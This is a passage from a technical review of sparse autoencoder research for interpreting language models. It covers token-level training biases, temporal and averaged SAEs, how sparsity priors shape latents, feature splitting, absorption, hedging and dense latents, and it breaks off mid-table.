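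## Training on one activation per token

Researchers usually run a model over many texts, pool the activations, shuffle them and train the SAE on random batches. The model's attention layers add information about earlier text to each activation, but the SAE processes each activation without its neighbours, and its loss adds up a separate error for each token. This makes the results easy to read, because the evidence for each label is a few highlighted words.

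The same setup can favour latents for single words. Suppose a passage has 50 different tokens, and each activation is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, one for the token with a squared length of 4 and one for the passage's topic with a squared length of 1. The dictionary has latents for tokens and for topics, but too few to cover every combination. With $k = 1$, using the token's latent every time gives the lowest error, which is 1 per token and 50 for the passage. Switching on a topic latent once for the whole passage would remove all of that error, but under the usual objective the topic latent would have to take up a place in the budget at each of the 50 tokens.

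### Common phrases fill the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, looked for this effect in a public SAE for GPT-2 small. They note that in a large web corpus, many short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. Short sequences also determine much of what an activation contains. When they removed all but the last three tokens of a text, GPT-2's activations for the final token stayed close to the originals in every layer. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its error by memorising common phrases.

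They estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The SAE also reconstructed frequent tokens more accurately than rare ones, as expected if it had memorised them. A minority of latents in layer 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and on inspection these were more semantically interesting than the others.

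Their remedy is to supply the token separately, so that the latents don't have to encode it:

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_t + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(\text{token}_t) .$$

The lookup table $W_{\text{lookup}}$ contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each vector starts as the activation that the model computes for that token without any context, and training then adjusts it. The latents only need to account for what the context adds.

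On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table needed about 25% fewer active latents to reconstruct activations equally well. Dooms and Wilhelm then rated the complexity of 20 latents from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE each latent came from, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning). The table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0 for a TopK SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for one with a sparsity penalty. The public SAE, which has no table, averaged 2.5. The three SAEs without the table therefore differed by up to 1.4 points, while the best SAE with the table scored only 0.5 points above the best without it. These averages are rough because each covers only 20 latents.

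The latents that fill the freed space are still fairly local. Dooms and Wilhelm list about 25 latents from the start of one dictionary, and only one of them responds to an overall theme, the plots of films. Most of the others respond to parts of words, pairs of words or patterns of punctuation.

A reader of the online version of *Tokenized SAEs* objected that the table should count towards the size of the dictionary. The table adds about 50,000 vectors, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, to a dictionary of 12,288 latents, and none of the added vectors counts towards L0. A fair comparison would use an ordinary SAE of the same total size. The objection weakens the claim about sparsity more than the claim about what the latents represent, because a larger ordinary SAE would probably have even more latents for single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found that latents in larger GPT-2 dictionaries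 each respond to fewer tokens.

Dooms and Wilhelm first presented this work at a workshop in 2024. Their only test of the table on a larger model was a short one on Pythia-1.4B, where it again improved reconstruction, but they did not rate the latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* covers 3.5 million latents from five models. Latents for one vocabulary item and its variants are concentrated in layer 0, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that token entropy rises with depth in trained models. These latents also become much rarer with scale in SAEs on the residual stream, so the GPT-2 percentages are a poor guide to larger models. However, a latent that responds to more than one token can still be about wording.

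### The assumption of independence over time

Frequency is not the only thing that pushes SAEs towards local patterns. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derive a second cause from the objective. Minimising a squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable latent activations under some prior belief about them. If the penalty is $\lambda R(z_t)$ at token $t$, the prior for a text of $T$ tokens is

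$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big) .$$

The prior is a product of one factor per token, so it treats latents at different tokens as independent. If a latent for Harry Potter is active at one token, the prior makes it no more likely to be active at the next. The factors are also identical, so the prior's expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as after 500 tokens.

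In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, however, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows steadily with position in the text. A combination of the preceding 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. An SAE can still keep a latent active through a whole paragraph if that helps reconstruct the activations, because a prior favors some solutions without ruling out others. But training doesn't reward it for doing so. Lubana and colleagues also prove that too small a budget makes an SAE break up curved structure.

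Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer computes the **predictable** part from the earlier activations, and this part can use any number of dictionary entries. An ordinary SAE then sparsely encodes the remainder, the **novel** part. Only the novel part has to be independent from one token to the next. They trained this on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and it reconstructed them about as well as ordinary SAEs.

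The comparison used texts where context matters more than individual words. In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes showed little of this pattern. In another set of stories, they mostly clustered by word, so that one "and" resembled another "and" elsewhere in the story. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, clustering the SAE codes suggested the misleading reading, while clustering the predictable codes gave the correct one.

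The strongest test uses a structure that the model can't have learned in training. Lubana and colleagues placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "car" on a small graph and took a random walk along its edges, listing the word at each step. After enough steps, the model predicts words that are neighbours on the graph, and a two-dimensional projection of its activations shows the graph's shape. The predictable codes showed this shape clearly, and the SAE codes only partly. Replacing the last token's predictable code with another word's changed the model's predictions to match the graph for four of nine words, while the same replacement with other kinds of code never did.

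Some of the smoothness of the predictable codes comes from the method. Each code is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so neighbouring tokens, which have nearly the same history, will have similar codes in almost any text. This doesn't explain why the codes change at event boundaries, or why the graph edits worked. A bigger limitation for judging readability is that Lubana and colleagues interpreted the predictable part using similarity maps rather than named latents. They applied the usual labelling procedure only to the novel part, where it produced familiar labels such as optimism and slang.

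### Latents that stay active for longer

Other researchers keep the sparse latents and encourage some of them to change slowly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level latents. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts, they add the penalty

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

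and a mirror image of it, where $z$ contains only the high-level latents and $s$ is cosine similarity. The penalty is small when a token's code resembles that of the token just before it and differs from those of tokens in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the latents could satisfy it by never changing.

On exam questions from many subjects, simple classifiers identified the subject and the question more accurately from these SAEs than from ordinary ones, and parts of speech almost as accurately. The latents, with labels such as "worship and spiritual practices", are about as easy to name as those of ordinary SAEs. Their average auto-interpretation score was the same on Gemma-2-2B (0.83) and slightly lower on Pythia-160M (0.81, against 0.83 and 0.85 for ordinary SAEs).

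The latents also depend on which tokens researchers choose to compare. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the question and fell by 0.10 for identifying parts of speech. They chose their penalty because linguists hold that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar is local. The penalty replaces the assumption that tokens are independent with one drawn from human theories of language, so it is not obviously a more neutral way to learn what a model represents.

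Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid deciding in advance which latents should be slow. Each latent $j$ has a state $u_j$, which at every token moves part of the way from its previous value towards the latent's new activation $a_j$. The closer $\lambda_j$ is to 1, the less the state moves:

$$u_{j,t} = a_{j,t} + \lambda_j\,\big(u_{j,t-1} - a_{j,t}\big) .$$

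The decoder reconstructs from the states, and training sets each decay factor $\lambda_j$. At $\lambda_j = 0.5$ a contribution halves with every token, while at 0.99 it halves about every 69 tokens. If slow latents did not help reconstruction, training would push every $\lambda_j$ towards zero. Most latents became fast, but a small group became very slow. A classifier using the slowest latents could track the subject of a text nearly as well as one using latents chosen with subject labels.

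The slow latents were harder to label. On Gemma-2-2B, the auto-interpretation score was 0.89 for the fast half of the dictionary and 0.79 for the slowest 1%. On Pythia-160M, the scores were 0.93 and 0.84. Fast latents are active more often on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. The labelling model can usually identify what a latent is about from a highlighted noun but gets very little information from a highlighted comma. The score is also based only on the momentary activation $a_j$, not the state that builds up from it. Luo and colleagues conclude that this evaluation is poorly suited to persistent latents, so the lower scores don't show that slow latents are less meaningful to people.

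### Averaging over whole passages

Averaging the activations before training removes token alignment. In the example with 50 tokens, the topic vector is the same at every token, so it keeps its squared length of 1 in the average. The 50 token vectors point in different directions and mostly cancel out, so their average has a squared length of only $4/50 = 0.08$. A dictionary with one latent will now learn the topic.

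In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged activations over each turn in conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B, an Alibaba chat model. One response in their data states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. On this response, the turn-averaged dictionary had active latents for wrong answers to digit puzzles and for confidently stating incorrect facts. A token-level dictionary of the same size had active latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand to illustrate the contrast.

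Their systematic tests favored token-level latents on one question and averaged latents on another. When a judge matched a list of latent labels to one of ten texts, it succeeded 95% of the time with token-level latents and 74% with averaged ones. When it chose which list described a text more completely, it preferred the averaged latents to those same token-level lists in about 80% of comparisons. Token-level latents pick out the details that distinguish a text from others, while averaged latents give a better overview. The second test measured completeness against a summary that Claude wrote under 24 headings, so it favors latents that correspond to what a language model would mention in English.

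In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a closely matched comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, a larger and much newer model than GPT-2 small. They trained one dictionary on single-token activations and another on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Both dictionaries used the same billion tokens and had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active at a time. A judge examined 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. Of the latents examined, 17.2% were high-level in the token-level dictionary and 34.8% in the chunk-level one.

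Wang and colleagues also looked for a latent that detects backtracking, where someone gives up on a plan and tries another. They rewrote passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The chunk-level latent detected 66% of these, and the latents from two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. One of the two, a temporal SAE, had been the best at detecting reasoning in the original passages, but its latents were evidently detecting the words people use when they reason. Both token-level dictionaries had plausible labels, and this failure appeared only on the rewritten passages.

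### A vocabulary with word-like frequencies

If token-level latents resemble words, they might also be usable as words. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with text retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors for search. They trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on a retriever's token activations. They then used the latents in place of words in BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

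BM25 suits the statistics of natural language, where the $r$-th most common word occurs roughly $1/r$ times as often as the most common one (Zipf's law). Clavié and colleagues found that the latents of one retriever, Nomic, roughly follow this pattern too, although the very common latents are more prominent than very common words. Across 15 search datasets, BM25 on Nomic's latents scored 0.526, compared with 0.521 for Nomic's own method. For an older retriever, Contriever, BM25 on latents scored 0.474 and the retriever's own method scored 0.415. BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419.

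The frequencies alone are weak evidence of what the retriever has learned, because the dictionary for the random lookup table, with one latent per word, would follow Zipf's law as closely as the text does. The search results are more informative. The same method scored only 0.245 on BERT, a language model not trained for search, so a useful set of latents depends on what the model has learned.

The latents are also less word-like than their frequencies suggest. Clavié and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to sort the latents into three kinds and checked 500 of the decisions by hand. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge". Another 10% respond to a narrow idea, such as buying, however it is worded. The rest respond to broad topics, such as archaeology. This SAE also learned from single tokens, so such training does not always produce a dictionary of words. Training for search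 probably makes topic a larger part of each token's activation. In the 50-token example, a topic vector longer than the token vectors would always take the single place in the budget.

Token alignment thus seems to make latents more word-like without making them more human-like in general. Latents trained on longer stretches of text have names like "confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts", which describes something people care about more than the presence of digits. Such latents should be hard to name if token alignment were the main source of human-readable concepts. Token alignment does make labels easy to check, because a judge can compare a highlighted word with a short phrase. The evidence is weaker on whether longer spans would also reveal concepts that people lack words for. Researchers gave the slow and averaged latents the same kind of English labels, and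 the predictable codes of Lubana and colleagues, which have no sparsity limit, still have no labels.

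## What a sparsity penalty rewards

An SAE that only had to reconstruct activations would have no reason to learn readable latents. Suppose a dictionary $D$ reconstructs every activation exactly, as $x = Dz$. Then for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$x = Dz = (DA)(A^{-1}z),$$

so a dictionary with the directions $DA$ does just as well, though its latents may look nothing like those of $D$. An overcomplete dictionary leaves more freedom still. The sparsity prior makes the choice, so its preferences can appear in the latents whatever the model is like.

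Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, spell out how a prior chooses. Assume that the data contain Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that each latent's strength follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails:

$$P(z) \propto \prod_i e^{-\theta |z_i|} .$$

The most probable strengths for a given activation are then the ones that minimise

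$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\theta\,\lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

which is the usual SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\theta$. A Gaussian prior would put a sum of squares in place of the sum of absolute values, and the result would be quite different. Take the activation $(1, 1)$ and three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. Among the exact reconstructions, the sum of squares is lowest when all three latents are active, at strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. The sum of absolute values is lowest when only the third latent is active, at 1.41. Lewicki and Sejnowski found the same contrast in a short segment of recorded speech, where the Gaussian prior needed far more sizeable coefficients than the Laplace prior.

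### Edges in photographs

The best-known success of a sparsity prior comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) took 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes and learned 192 patterns whose weighted sums reconstruct the patches, with a penalty for spreading the weights over many patterns. Three different penalties, including the sum of the weights' absolute values, gave similar results. Most of the learned patterns were localised and oriented, rather like short edges, and each had its own position, angle and scale. Simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to such patterns.

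Principal component analysis, which requires perpendicular patterns and uncorrelated weights, did not produce the sparse patterns. Its patterns extended over the whole patch, and most resembled no known type of cell. Olshausen and Field point out that noise images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photographs yield components that look the same. So, unlike the sparse patterns, the components don't depend on edges.

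This match is good evidence that a sparsity prior can find structure that exists independently of it, because physiologists had measured the cells without using a dictionary. The match was reasonable but not exact. For example, the learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the ratio for the cells was about 2. Researchers who train SAEs on language models rarely have an independent measurement to compare their latents with.

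The same experiment shows that sparse activity by itself proves little. Kurtosis measures how strongly a distribution combines a sharp peak with long tails, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. The weights of the learned patterns had a kurtosis of 20, but the weights of random patterns, before any learning, had a kurtosis of 7 because the cost function had made even those weights fairly sparse.

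### Red squares

The Apollo Research post's example of coloured shapes can be worked out in numbers if each activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction, and all the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. One dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape. Another has a latent for each combination, so its "red square" latent has direction $(\text{red} + \text{square})/\sqrt{2}$ and needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

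| | Separate latents | Combination latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squared strengths | 2 | 2 |
| Latents needed for 2 colours and 2 shapes | 4 | 4 |
| Latents needed for 10 colours and 10 shapes | 20 | 100 |

With two colours and two shapes, latents for combinations are sparser by either measure and need no more latents than separate colours and shapes. With ten of each, the better choice depends on the size of the dictionary. Twenty combination latents could reconstruct only 20 of the 100 pairs exactly, so a dictionary of 20 will do better with separate colours and shapes unless a few pairs are much more common than the rest. A dictionary of 100 has room for all the combinations. None of these comparisons depends on how the model's later layers use colour and shape.

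*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested the two-by-two case. The experimenters trained a tiny network to compress such pairs into two dimensions, then trained SAEs on the result. The SAEs mostly learned combinations. Of five SAEs with the same settings, only one found any separate features. When the strengths of the two features varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

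Commenters disagreed that this was a failure. In the plane of the network's activations, colour lies along one axis and shape along the other, so the four pairs lie on the diagonals. A different choice of axes could have produced the same points, and the SAE's training data don't show which axes the experimenters had in mind. One of the experimenters accepted this for the first dataset. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to language models, where the SAE's training data don't determine whether "red square" is one unit or two.

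Combinations can also take the place of other features in the dictionary. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, considers a dictionary with three latents and a model with three features, two of which are common and often occur together. The SAE may use its third latent for the common pair and leave out the rare feature. If all features have strength 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, giving the pair its own latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, while omitting the rare feature raises it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The exchange therefore lowers the average loss once the pair is about 16 times as common as the rare feature, and frequency differences of that size are ordinary in text.

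### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found that broad latents break up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, which they called feature splitting. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary with 16,384 had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model's own features might be even more fine-grained, and that small dictionaries summarise them.

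Till proposes that the model has a feature for "the" and others for the subject of the text, and that the SAE learns whichever combinations are common enough to justify a latent. A larger dictionary has room for rarer combinations. This predicts the clusters that Bricken and colleagues saw, because latents that share the "the" direction will be similar in direction and meaning. It also fits the arithmetic for colours and shapes. The two explanations make different predictions about the model, but both predict narrower latents in larger dictionaries, so splitting alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

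Till proposed adding a penalty on latents with similar directions. If the model's features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should reduce reconstruction quality only slightly. A reader tried it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with 18 active latents instead of 17. The reader ran only a quick test and didn't check whether the latents for combinations had disappeared. Still, the result suggests that two dictionaries with different priors can describe the same activations almost equally well.

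Absorption is a related problem that does not require a larger dictionary. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "the word *short*". Both are present on the word "short", and activating a latent for each gives an L1 penalty of 2. If the SAE instead tilts the "short" latent towards the "starts with S" direction, that latent can represent both features with a penalty of 1.41, and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "short". Colours and shapes needed a new latent for each combination, but here the existing "short" latent can change direction because "short" always starts with S.

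Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, looked for this in many SAEs. They used the first letter of each token as a test because the correct answer is known for every token. Latents that seemed to stand for a letter failed to activate on some tokens beginning with it. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to fix the problem.

Absorption makes labels unreliable in a way that is hard to notice. Someone who reads the texts that activate the latent will see only words that start with S and will label it that way. The label will also predict the latent's activity well, because the exceptions are few. But the latent really means something like "starts with S, except in words that have their own latent", which nobody would propose as a concept.

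### Dictionaries that are too small or too sparse

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid feature splitting and absorption can cause a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When a dictionary has no room for a feature, the latents for correlated features take on part of its direction. In the paper's smallest experiment, one feature occurred in 20% of the cases where another did and never without it. An SAE with a single latent should ideally have learned only the more common feature, but it learned a mixture, with about a quarter as much of the rarer feature as of the common one. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the feature that had no latent of its own.

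Unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty, hedging comes from the reconstruction error, because getting two features partly right can give a lower squared error than getting one exactly right. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging only where the features were positively correlated and each also occurred alone. It made no difference in the other cases.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to finished SAEs and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that now have their own latents, their directions should shift accordingly. The shift was larger than chance at every size the researchers tried, up to 65,536 latents, and was far larger in narrow dictionaries than in wide ones. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute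 used to link to style sheets and other files.

Hedging and absorption trade off against each other. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The small inner dictionaries reduce absorption by keeping broad latents free of gaps, but they hedge more because they are narrow. Chanin and colleagues improved several test scores by reducing the weight of the inner dictionaries, but both problems remained.

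The number of active latents, or L0, causes a similar problem because it changes the directions that an SAE learns. Many papers compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as though L0 only determined how much detail an SAE keeps. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests the effect of L0 on artificial activations made from five features, two of which were active on average, with one feature correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct directions, but training moved it away from them. The latents for the other four features each picked up part of the feature correlated with them.

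In a larger version with 50 features, 11 were active on average, and SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features, so a researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one. An SAE that started with too low an L0 did not fully recover when L0 was raised to 11 later in training, but one that started too high did.

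Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average similarity between the dictionary's directions, because directions that mix some of the same features resemble each other. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers based on a few latents worked best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random networks used an L0 of 32, though on different models, for which the best value may differ.

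The estimate is rough. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values. At an L0 of 750, some latents in another layer seemed to become purer and others more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits all latents. The idea of a correct L0 also assumes that the model's features are directions that are either present or absent.

This mixing probably makes latents less accurate without making them much harder to name. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". The texts that activate this latent most would still be French poems. The error would matter more to someone who strengthens the latent to steer the model, because doing so would also push the model's activations in a negative "Harry Potter" direction, which may not correspond to anything the model has represented.

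### What each encoder can pick out

SAEs also differ in how their encoders decide which latents are active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the concepts an SAE can find. For each type of encoder, it describes the region of activation space in which a latent is active. A latent can match a concept exactly only if a region of that shape can contain all the activations for the concept and no others. JumpReLU, one of these encoders, works like ReLU but sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

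| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts | What it missed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | everything on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | a concept surrounded by others |
| TopK | wedges that widen from a common point | concepts differ in direction and have equal numbers of dimensions | concepts with more than $k$ dimensions |

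ReLU and JumpReLU latents have flat activation boundaries because each latent is active whenever one weighted sum exceeds a fixed value. TopK keeps only the largest activations, so the region where each latent is active depends on the other latents. This makes the regions more flexible, but TopK uses the same number of latents for a simple concept as for a complicated one.

Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line can easily separate a cluster far from the origin from the rest, but not one nearer to it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect $F_1$ score for a far cluster but never exceeded about 0.5 for a near one, whatever the sparsity. TopK did moderately on both.

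In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK accounted for 80% of the variance in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% for nearly all of them.

To show that other assumptions give other results, the researchers designed an encoder called SpaDE. It measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and activates latents for the nearest ones, and the number it activates can vary. On the artificial clusters, it found both the near and the far concepts. The researchers also compared the encoders on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and on DINOv2, a vision model, using photographs from ten classes. In the language model, SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. On the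 photographs, it had the most selective latents for all ten classes, with perfect scores for four, including gas pumps and a breed of spaniel. But SpaDE also assumes that concepts lie at a distance from each other, and it can divide a concept too finely.

These results are evidence that sparse encoders are not neutral, but weaker evidence that SAEs favour human concepts over others. The concepts that ReLU and TopK encoders handled badly were parts of speech and classes of photograph, which people already have names for, and a different encoder recovered more of them. The bias in these experiments depended on how a concept's activations were arranged and had little to do with whether people have a word for it. The experiments could not have detected an unfamiliar concept, because the scores used human categories. Hindupur and colleagues also tested only mutually exclusive concepts, so an image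 could show a gas pump or a spaniel but never both.

### Conditions that every optimal dictionary meets

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, takes a more general approach and asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the L1 loss, regardless of where the activations come from. The most useful result concerns pairs of latents. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their strengths, $\bar z_2$ the average strength of latent 2 over the data, and $\theta$ the angle between their directions. If each latent is sometimes off, an optimal dictionary has to satisfy

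$$\min_{z_1 = 0}\left(\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1\right) \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_1 = 0}\left(\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1\right),$$

where the minimum and maximum are over the inputs on which latent 1 is off. The same condition has to hold with the two latents exchanged.

Suppose the latents are independent and each is active less than half the time. Among the inputs where latent 1 is off, latent 2 is sometimes off too, which makes the left side −1. On other inputs in this group, latent 2 is at least twice its average, which makes the right side 1 or more. The condition then allows every possible angle, so it does not disturb features that activate independently.

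Suppose latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so both sides equal −1 and $\cos\theta$ must be 1. The two latents would then have the same direction, which would make them one latent. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that is active only when another is, even if the model has separate units for "dog" and "labrador" and uses both.

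Splitting and absorption both meet this condition by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, while absorption keeps a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors. Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that the dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary has "dog" but no room for "labrador", the "dog" latent has to include some of the labrador direction, which is the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found. The lack of overlapping broad and narrow latents in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the model lacks hierarchies.

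Making the dictionary larger doesn't fix this. If an activation uses two latents with different directions, replacing them with one latent that points straight at the activation lowers the L1. With enough latents, the loss is lowest when every distinct direction in the data has its own latent, except for points too close to the centre to be worth encoding. There is therefore no natural point at which the dictionary has found the model's features, splitting stops, and extra latents stay unused. Leask and colleagues (2025), whom Dorrell cites on splitting, argue that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single set of units that is right for any dictionary size.

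Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 14 million ordered pairs, drawn from the 3,700 latents active often enough to test, showed no violations on the kind of web text used for training, and there were none on English Wikipedia. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. They also appeared when Dorrell applied the SAE to other layers of GPT-2, and became more frequent with distance from layer 8.

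Two of the violations show how labels can fail on unfamiliar text. A latent for French loan words, rare in English, was active throughout French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for words like "as" was active. In code, a latent that responded to nested indentation was active only when a more general latent for spacing was. On ordinary web text, the indentation latent responds to islands and beaches. A researcher using web text would have labelled it a geographical concept, and the label would have scored well on similar text.

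The perfect result on the training data is almost no evidence about GPT-2, since any dictionary that minimises this loss has to pass. A well-trained SAE for a random network should pass too. The failures elsewhere are more informative, because they show that the arrangement of latents suits a particular layer and body of text. A dictionary trained on French or on code would have had to divide the same model's activations differently. However, a dictionary can meet Dorrell's conditions without being optimal. The conditions also concern the ideal L1 problem and not a particular encoder, so they do not directly cover TopK.

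### Finding concepts or making them

Sparse latents are often readable, perhaps because human concepts are sparse too. The world contains many kinds of things, but only a few are present at any moment, and people have words for many of them partly because they come and go separately. A model that predicts text about the world would benefit from representing it in the same way. A sparsity prior would then find these features because the model already contains them, much as Olshausen and Field's method found edges. Dorrell's result for independent features fits this account, since the loss leaves them unchanged.

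The opposite explanation is that the prior produces concept-like units from whatever it is applied to. "Red square" is rare, specific and easy to name, and would be so even if the model had only the features "red" and "square". Splitting can produce any number of such units. Their readability isn't evidence against this explanation, because a combination of two nameable features is usually nameable too.

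Removing the prior and checking whether the latents become unreadable can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that they will. Principal component analysis comes close to this test, and it gives vague patterns for photographs. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with older methods gives a similar result. The other methods may be missing real concepts, or the sparsity prior may be manufacturing concepts that the other methods don't.

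Hierarchies are a better test of whether the prior finds human concepts. Most human vocabulary is layered, and people use both "dog" and "labrador". If the prior simply found human concepts, it should keep both, but the L1 loss rules this out. In all of these examples, though, the colours, shapes and first letters are already in the activations, and the penalty determines how they are divided among latents. A latent labelled "starts with S" is therefore decent evidence that the activations carry information about first letters, but much weaker evidence that the model has a unit with the same boundaries as the latent.

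## Dense and continuous structure that sparse dictionaries break up

A sparsity prior suits units that are rarely active and have one direction each. A model may also represent things that are always present, such as how far it is into a paragraph, or quantities that vary along a curve. Lubana and colleagues found that activations grow denser over a text, which suggests that some structure is of this kind. A dictionary can reconstruct such structure only by dividing it among latents, and someone who reads the latents one at a time may not recognise it. Such structure is therefore a natural place to look for units that people lack words for, if models have any.

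### Latents that are active much of the time

SAEs usually contain some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers have often suspected that these are training failures, and Cho and colleagues used a similar threshold to count "fake features". Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained an SAE, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

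The activations therefore contain dense structure, but the experiment had no random baseline, so it doesn't show that the model learned this structure. In the informal experiment on Pythia-70M, most latents of the randomised model were dense too. The functions of the dense latents are better evidence that the structure is learned.

Many of them form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues gave each latent a score,

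$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions. For two opposite latents both cosines are near −1, so the score is near 1. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. A latent's strength can't be negative, so a single latent can represent only half of a line, and a quantity that moves both ways needs two. Labelling then gives each half its own name, and one variable looks like two concepts.

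Sun and colleagues identified what several groups of dense latents track:

| Group | What the latents track | Where in Gemma-2-2B |
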